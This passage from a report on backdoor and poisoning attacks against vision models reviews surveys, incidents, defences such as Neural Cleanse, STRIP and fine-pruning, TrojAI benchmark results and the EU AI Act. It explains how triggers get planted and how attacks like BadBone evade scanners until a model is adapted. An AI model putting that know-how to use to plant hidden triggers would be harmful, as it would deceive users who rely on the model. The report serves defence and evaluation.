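I would state the criticism in terms of minimum requirements, because a company that takes 60% of its data from the web is also open to an attack that needs 20%.

 Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, and count 40.6% of the sample as exposed to an attack that needs 5% of the data.

The more serious difficulty is that no single attacker controls everything a company takes from the web. At 2022 prices, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.01% and 0.6% of the images in the web datasets that Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined. Wenger and colleagues tested their accessories with a quarter of the training set poisoned, which is far above that range. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack needed 57 images in about 600,000, or slightly less than 0.01%.

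### Limits of the survey

Seventy of the 271 respondents left part of the questionnaire blank, but the percentages are still out of all 271. About a quarter of all respondents skipped at least one question about access. If they would have answered like the rest, the 4.7% could rise to about 6% and the 34.6% to about 46%. All the answers are self-reported, and practitioners may not know everything that outsiders can access.

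The sample also covers every kind of AI. At least 53% of respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values. Even a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so most respondents probably weren't building image classifiers. The answers date from mid-2023, and companies may now rely more on other people's models.

The survey also doesn't settle whether users accept a model on clean accuracy alone. Grosse and colleagues asked how easily respondents could notice an attack or judge the quality of their training data, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier surveys that are slightly more relevant. In a 2020 survey, most participants from 28 companies didn't know how to respond to attacks on their models, though poisoning was their main worry.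 A 2021 survey found that many developers had never thought about securing their models. Such people are unlikely to search a model for triggers, but the summaries don't describe the tests they run before adopting one.

### The case for doubting the threat

Apruzzese and colleagues think this lack of concern is partly rational. Attackers and defenders both have limited budgets, so attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders deal with the most likely attacks first. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said many common attacks already get past detection and asked of adversarial examples, "why prioritize this one?"

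Apruzzese and colleagues draw their evidence from working systems. In July 2022, a security company's detector for phishing websites gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The researchers reviewed these pages and found that most looked unlike anything in the training data, while others used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past several layers of checks, many of which don't use deep learning, so defeating one model achieves little.

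Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) compares attacks on machine learning with attacks on cryptography, where breaking into the computer is usually easier than breaking the mathematics. Eykholt and Ahmed (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise researchers for assuming that attackers can bypass any defence outside the model.

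Most of this evidence concerns adversarial examples and applies only partly to backdoors. An attacker can use a simple backdoor tactic, such as a sticker and some wrong labels, without computing a gradient (the direction in which changing the pixels would most affect the model's answer). Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, and suggested cutting off anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. An attacker whose backdoor trigger works the first time would never reach that limit. But he still has to get into the training pipeline, and someone who can do that can often steal or sabotage something more directly.

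Raff and colleagues put the defender's side into a formula. Suppose a defence lowers a model's accuracy from $A$ to $A - z$, and a fraction $p$ of all predictions are attacks that would succeed without it. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$, the defence breaks even, before the cost of building it, when

$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1 - p)\,z.$$

With equal costs this reduces to $z = pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy that faces an attack in 1% of predictions, the company can accept a loss of at most 0.95 points of accuracy from the defence. If only one prediction in a million is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to about a ten-thousandth of a point. If that one attack costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss rises to about 0.94 points. An attacker may use a backdoor only once, so the decision depends on how much damage that one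 use could do. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

They rate poisoning as unrealistic for attackers with little or partial knowledge and impractical for those with full knowledge, and they set its probability near zero based on their own judgement. They do describe one realistic threat, in which a hacker compromises a supplier and tampers with models that its customers use. Grosse and colleagues found more companies exposed to this route, through downloaded models, than to any other.

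### Recorded incidents

This report counts an incident as a confirmed case only if it involves a vision model in actual use, a hidden response that someone planted with malicious intent, and a trigger that sets it off. Raff and colleagues looked for real attacks of all kinds in published surveys, well-known papers and above all MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and ended up with eight cases. The table sorts these and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which they discuss separately.

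| Kind of event | Cases |
|---|---|
| Criminal act | Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check, and obtained $77 million |
| Researchers' demonstration or disclosure | Evading a malware detector; evading a spam filter; copying a translation model; a printed patch on a hat against face recognition; a sound that fools speaker verification |
| Exposed data | A face-recognition service left its training data and code open to anyone |
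| Poisoning without a trigger | Twitter users taught Tay to post racist messages |
| Dispute between companies | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results |
| Malicious code in a model file | None of these cases |

None of these incidents is a triggered backdoor. Raff and colleagues list two of them, the hat and the exposed face data, under poisoning, but neither belongs there. The hat is an adversarial example because it fools a model that has already been trained. Someone could have tampered with the exposed data, but there is no sign that anyone did. Raff and colleagues report that they searched specifically for poisoning by attackers with little or partial knowledge and found no examples. The incidents include no case of harmful code in a model file, which would not have counted as a triggered backdoor either.

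Raff and colleagues discount published "real-world" attacks for several reasons. Sometimes the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, or ordinary security would have stopped the attack. Some attacks took place only on curated research data, and others were the work of academics or security testers who meant no harm. In four of the eight cases, they think the attack wouldn't have given a real attacker what he wanted. For example, the translation attack copied one pair of languages, and a thief who wanted the whole product would have had to repeat it more than 5,000 times. The hat is meant to hide its wearer from a camera, but it makes the wearer conspicuous. A backdoor triggered by ordinary sunglasses would avoid that particular objection.

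Other searches also found nothing, though they looked for different things. By February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues had found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, but they weren't looking for backdoors. The 2025 version of Raff and colleagues' paper cites a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks that identified no real-life examples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found no malicious images on the few thousand changed domains they checked. Grosse and colleagues do mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real-world poisoning, but don't say whether any of it involved a trigger.

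None of these records contains a confirmed malicious backdoor in a deployed vision model. They end in 2023 at the latest, so they can't rule out a later case.

### How much the silence proves

A backdoor is meant to go unnoticed, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for, say, ransomware, which announces itself to the victim. Suppose attackers have used $N$ backdoors and each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming publicly known. The probability that none has is

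$$(1-d)^N.$$

If half of all attacks come to light, the chance that the record contains no cases falls below 5% after five attacks. If 1% do, that takes about 300 attacks.

For an attack to enter the record, somebody has to notice a wrong answer, suspect tampering, confirm it and publish the finding. If each step has an even chance once the one before it has happened, $d$, the chance that an attack enters the record, is about 6%, and even 46 attacks could leave no trace. Suspecting tampering may be the hardest step, because vision models make many ordinary errors and an operator who finds a misread sign has little reason to suspect sabotage. A backdoor that its maker never uses may never produce a wrong answer.

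Apruzzese and colleagues concede a similar point about adversarial examples. They describe proving that no such attacks occur as a *probatio diabolica*, a demand for impossible proof, and want better forensic methods for finding out whether they do. Backdoors leave investigators somewhat more evidence, since the altered weights remain in the model and the poisoned images may remain in the training set. Large losses also tend to attract investigators, as the tax fraud did. The lack of reported incidents is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, costly attacks than against a few quiet ones.

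Secrecy makes the absence of recorded incidents less informative, and so makes the near-zero probability that Raff and colleagues assign to poisoning less certain, but it isn't evidence that attacks are happening. A deliberate search, like the one Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues made of changed domains, is more informative because it doesn't depend on a victim noticing anything. Someone could search the most downloaded vision models in the same way, but a clean result would be only as reliable as the scanner.

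## Tests of defences and scanners

The defences available against a possible backdoor depend on what the user can examine. A company that collected its own photographs can look for odd ones. Someone who downloaded a model usually has only the weights, and a customer who sends images to someone else's server can see only the inputs and outputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods start from a finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar division in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which lists cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the model.

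### Filtering the training data

The simplest filters look for wrong labels, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry did with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. Others look for images that a network processes in an unusual way. Spectral Signatures, a filter from 2018, works like this:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each class, run every image with that label through the model and record the features $r_i$ that a late layer computes.
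3. Subtract the class average $\bar{r}$ and find the direction $v$ along which the features vary most.
4. Give each image the score $s_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train again.

In the earlier example of 500 pictures mislabelled "airplane", the white square tends to shift all of them in the same direction. Real airplanes vary in many directions, so the poisoned pictures should get the highest scores.

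The user doesn't know which class the attacker chose or how many images they poisoned. If the attacker poisoned 500 images in one of ten classes, removing 500 images from each class would discard at least 4,500 ordinary images, and removing fewer would leave some poisoned images in.

### Searching a model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known scanner for trained models. It needs the weights and some clean images, but no training data. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it as a search for shortcuts. Getting a model to label every picture "airplane" normally takes a large change to the pictures, but in a backdoored model adding a small square is enough.

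For each class $t$, the scanner looks for the smallest patch that sends clean images $x_i$ into that class:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_i l\big(\Theta,\ x_i \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,\ t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

Here $p$ is the pattern and $m$ is the mask that determines where it goes. The first term is small when the patch works, the second is small when the patch covers few pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The weights $\Theta$ stay fixed, so this is nearly the same calculation used to make an adversarial patch.

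The scanner then checks whether one class has an unusually small patch. Suppose a model has ten classes, and the patches cover 62, 71, 55, 68, 74, 59, 66, 80 and 64 pixels for nine of them and 12 for "airplane". The median is 65. The distances from the median are 3, 6, 10, 3, 9, 6, 1, 15, 1 and 53, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index for "airplane" is therefore

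$$\frac{|12 - 65|}{1.4826 \times 6} \approx 6.0 .$$

Any index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, so the scanner flags this model and identifies "airplane" as the probable target. The next smallest patch, at 55 pixels, has an index of 1.1.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but an index above 2 doesn't imply that probability. If patch sizes in a clean model follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes will fall that far below the median by chance. With ten independent classes, about one clean model in five would have at least one such class, and with 100 classes about nine in ten would. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

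*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes both false alarms and missed triggers with Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the scanner could find a highly successful trigger for any class, including classes that nobody had poisoned. One trigger it reconstructed for "airplane" looked like an airplane. These false alarms are consistent with the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found. The search can also end at a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find.

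Scanning is also slow, because the search has to run once for each class, or 1,000 times for an ImageNet model. Object detectors take even longer to scan, since a patch could affect many boxes in an image. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives an average time of 50 hours per detector for Neural Cleanse and similar scanners. Researchers at Purdue University built a scanner that takes a few hundred seconds.

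People can also inspect a reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to reconstruct 16 triggers that the organisers had planted in one ImageNet model, and 100 people then tried to identify each result from eight options. With the second-best entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 5% a texture like elephant skin. Guessing would give 12.5%. An ordinary user would probably do worse, because the teams knew that the model had backdoors and the organisers had told them what 12 of the triggers were.

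### Pruning and fine-tuning

A user can try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Fine-pruning, a defence from 2018, targets neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model. The user runs clean images through the model, notes which neurons hardly ever respond, and switches them off one by one until accuracy begins to fall. She then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean images to recover some of the lost accuracy.

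Pruning can do more harm than the backdoor would. SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, tried a simple form of pruning on traffic-sign classifiers. After pruning, the triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71% for the backdoored models and 51% for models that had never had a backdoor. SRI used pruning as a baseline for its own method and had little reason to tune it carefully, so a better-tuned version might do less damage.

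Fine-tuning all the layers is a gentler defence. According to Goldblum and colleagues, it removes the basic kind of backdoor but not one made by altering the computation graph. In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the user fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean images, then trains the original to respond as the copy does. NAD's inventors claimed that it worked with 5% of the clean training data.

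Removing a backdoor is much easier once somebody knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues compared how a model responds to the same images with and without the trigger. They averaged the differences and removed the resulting direction from the model's weights. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. They don't offer this as a defence because a user normally has no triggered images, though an operator investigating an actual attack might have some.

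### Screening images as they arrive

STRIP, another early defence, runs while the system is in use. It blends each incoming image with several clean pictures and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A stop sign blended with a truck or a tree is hard to classify, so the model should divide its probability among several classes. If the image contains a trigger that overrides everything else, the model keeps predicting the target class with high confidence.

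Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c .$$

Four classes at 25% each give an entropy of 2 bits, while one class at 99% and another at 1% give 0.08 bits. The user averages the entropy over the blends and rejects images whose average is below a threshold. She sets the threshold on clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it.

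For a door where a camera checks a few hundred faces a day, that would mean a few false alarms, which a guard could handle. For a car camera that takes 30 frames a second, it would mean 18 a minute. With ten blends per frame, the car's computer would also have to classify 330 images a second instead of 30. But screening has an advantage over scanning, because a rejected image may contain the trigger, which an investigator needs.

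### What the 2025 review found

Most papers offer little basis for comparing these methods under equal conditions. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet collection. Their conclusion instead gives 73% as the share tested *only* on the two small datasets, which is a much stronger claim. The most common attacks in these tests were BadNets and the blended patterns of Chen and colleagues, both from 2017. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes, and most didn't discuss how it affects a clean model.

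About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. This fits poorly with the introduction's claim that researchers almost never test against such attackers, though the 58% may include papers that considered one only briefly. About four in ten defences have no published result against such an attacker.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 15 or 16 defences (they give both numbers). They used three datasets, four types of network and five attacks, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training set. The table shows some of their averages, in per cent, for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

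| Defence | Attack success rate, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy, nothing poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures, filters training data | 63.5 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| Metasift, filters training data | 22.7 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| PDB, changes the training process | 36.7 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| NAD, fine-tunes the model | 33.2 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| I-BAU, retrains the model to ignore triggers | 24.6 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
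| Scale-Up, screens inputs | 62.4 | 63.2 | 62.4 |
| BadExpert, screens inputs | 73.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

The last column shows the model's accuracy when a user applies each defence to a clean dataset. Accuracy was 82.4% with BadExpert and 12.6% with Metasift. The figures for the two input screens may include only the triggered images that got through, in which case they don't show how many the screens stopped.

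Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the attack. Against patches and blended patterns, PDB and NAD cut the success rate to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. So a careful user had a good chance of removing the kind of backdoor that a sticker sets off, at least on small images. Much of the remaining attack success came from Narcissus, which uses correctly labelled images.

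On ImageNet, Metasift reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%, although it had ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100. Every other defence left the backdoor working in most conditions, destroyed the model's accuracy or failed to finish. NAD, one of the best defences on small images, destroyed accuracy. Most papers rely on small datasets, and results on those did not predict the results on ImageNet.

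Some of these failures may be due to the settings. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its inventors' default values and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. But a user who doesn't know whether her model has a backdoor can't measure the attack success rate to tune a defence, so she might well use the defaults too. The results also depend partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times with each defence, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

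One trial tested three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, on ten poisoned models for each setup. The scanners detected successful BadNets attacks on several types of network but missed successful Narcissus attacks. The trial used only poisoned models, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

Karayalçin and colleagues note that defences which work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers, a newer design, and that two defences made for transformers work well only against patches. Most of the reviewed papers used ResNets, which are convolutional.

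### TrojAI

The largest independent test of scanners was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2020. Research teams developed detectors on sample models, some with backdoors and some without, then submitted the software to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. One of the sample sets contained 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored.

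The final report scores the detectors by AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The report lists trigger-inversion scores for five rounds on image classifiers, and the best score in each round was between 0.86 and 0.93. Another team's detector scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of these rounds. In two rounds on object-detection models, the best scores were 0.96 and 0.93.

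The share of backdoored models a detector finds depends on how many false alarms its user accepts, so an AUC alone does not give a detection rate. If the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models finds about 67% of backdoored ones at an AUC of 0.93 and about 45% at an AUC of 0.86.

Even the better detector would be awkward to use on a model hub. If 10 out of 10,000 models had backdoors, it would find about seven of them and also flag about 500 clean models, so roughly one alarm in 70 would be real. A company that scans a single model before installing it in a car could investigate a false alarm, but the detector would still have a one-in-three chance of missing a real backdoor.

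The TrojAI figures probably overstate how well the detectors work, because the teams knew from the samples roughly what kinds of model and trigger to expect. NIST tested detectors from three early image rounds on models from the other two, and many did much worse than in their own round. One team's detector did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth. Some later entries from another team also did well on an earlier round, so the problem shrank with experience. Reese and colleagues still describe many detectors as extremely sensitive to how the developer trained the model, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data.

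TrojAI tested removal as well, and scored it by a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. A defence that lowers the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. SRI's own method, which corrects the model's internal signals while it runs, scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both) on traffic signs, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. Triggers still worked 7% of the time. SRI had trained the method on known backdoored models of a similar kind, and an ordinary user has no such collection.

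In the programme's final conclusions, Reese and colleagues say that detecting a backdoor is feasible but that nobody can yet guarantee its complete removal. They also found that natural triggers kept causing false alarms, and that a method developed for one kind of AI needed a lot of work before it could be used on another. They recommend combining several safeguards.

### A scan that comes too early

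BadBone, a laboratory attack from 2026, shows that the timing of a scan can matter as much as its quality. It targets large pre-trained models that users adapt to their own tasks. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that in one test the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before the user adapted the model, the same rate as in a clean model. Afterwards, it worked close to 99% of the time.

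The researchers tested three published scanners and three published removal methods on the six poisoned models. Two of the scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six models clean. The third, MNTD, flagged the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. One of the removal methods suppressed the backdoor but left the model too inaccurate to be useful.

The attack works only if the attacker supplies the model and knows roughly what the victim will use it for, and the victim adapts it in one particular way. Help Net Security found no record of the attack in a deployed system. But a company that scans models only when it downloads them would have missed this attack. Scanning the adapted model too would make sense, although these results don't show whether the scanners would find the backdoor.

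### Safeguards that don't depend on statistics

A user can also make it harder for an attacker to reach the model, or limit what an attacker gains by reaching it. Each of these safeguards stops only some attackers, but they work the same way whether a trigger is conspicuous or subtle. Even the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues don't help an attacker get past access restrictions.

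| Safeguard | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Unknown publishers and people who offer altered copies | Insiders at the trusted source, and anyone who poisoned its data | Less choice, often a higher price |
| Signed models | Anyone who replaces the file after the publisher signs it | The publisher, and anyone who tampered earlier | Guarding the signing key and checking every file |
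| Dataset checksums | Buyers of expired domains | Whoever supplied the original picture or label | Losing pictures that have changed for honest reasons |
| Retraining from scratch | Outsourced trainers and publishers of pre-trained models | Data contributors, labellers, authors of training code and insiders | Computing time, skilled staff and enough trusted data |
| Human checks of the data | Labellers and contributors who use wrong labels | Contributors whose labels look right | Wages |
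| A second sensor or a badge | Anyone who can fool only one of the two checks | Someone who can defeat both | Equipment, and more delays for honest users |

A publisher can sign a checksum of a model file so that anyone with the public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. This would have protected users of the Caffe Model Zoo against someone who edited the wiki page, as long as they got the public key from somewhere else. The signature doesn't show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. A signed record of who trained the model, on which data and with which code would give users more information, but they would still have to trust the people who wrote it.

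Human checks work best on small datasets. At five seconds an image, a second person could label 50,000 pictures in about 70 hours, which a company building a safety system can easily afford. The 408 million images of LAION-400M would take one person more than 280 working years. At that scale, checksums are easy to run but protect against only one route of attack, and filters have to provide most of the other protection.

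Signatures and checksums would not protect the face-recognition door, because the accomplice tampers with the pictures before anyone signs or records them. Retraining on the same pictures would put the same backdoor into the new model. But an employee who knows the chief executive could look through a few hundred photographs in an hour and would notice strangers in sunglasses labelled with her name.

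A driver-assistance company that downloads a pre-trained model can't inspect the training data, but it can verify the publisher's signature, retrain all the layers on its own images and scan the resulting model for backdoors. If all of that failed, a map of stop sign locations would still help.

### The legal duty in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). The article doesn't prescribe a particular scanner or a minimum detection rate, so a developer could presumably comply by using a mixture of the safeguards above.

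The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to a skin-cancer screening model. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules, and a face-recognition system that only controls access to a building is probably not high-risk under the Act.
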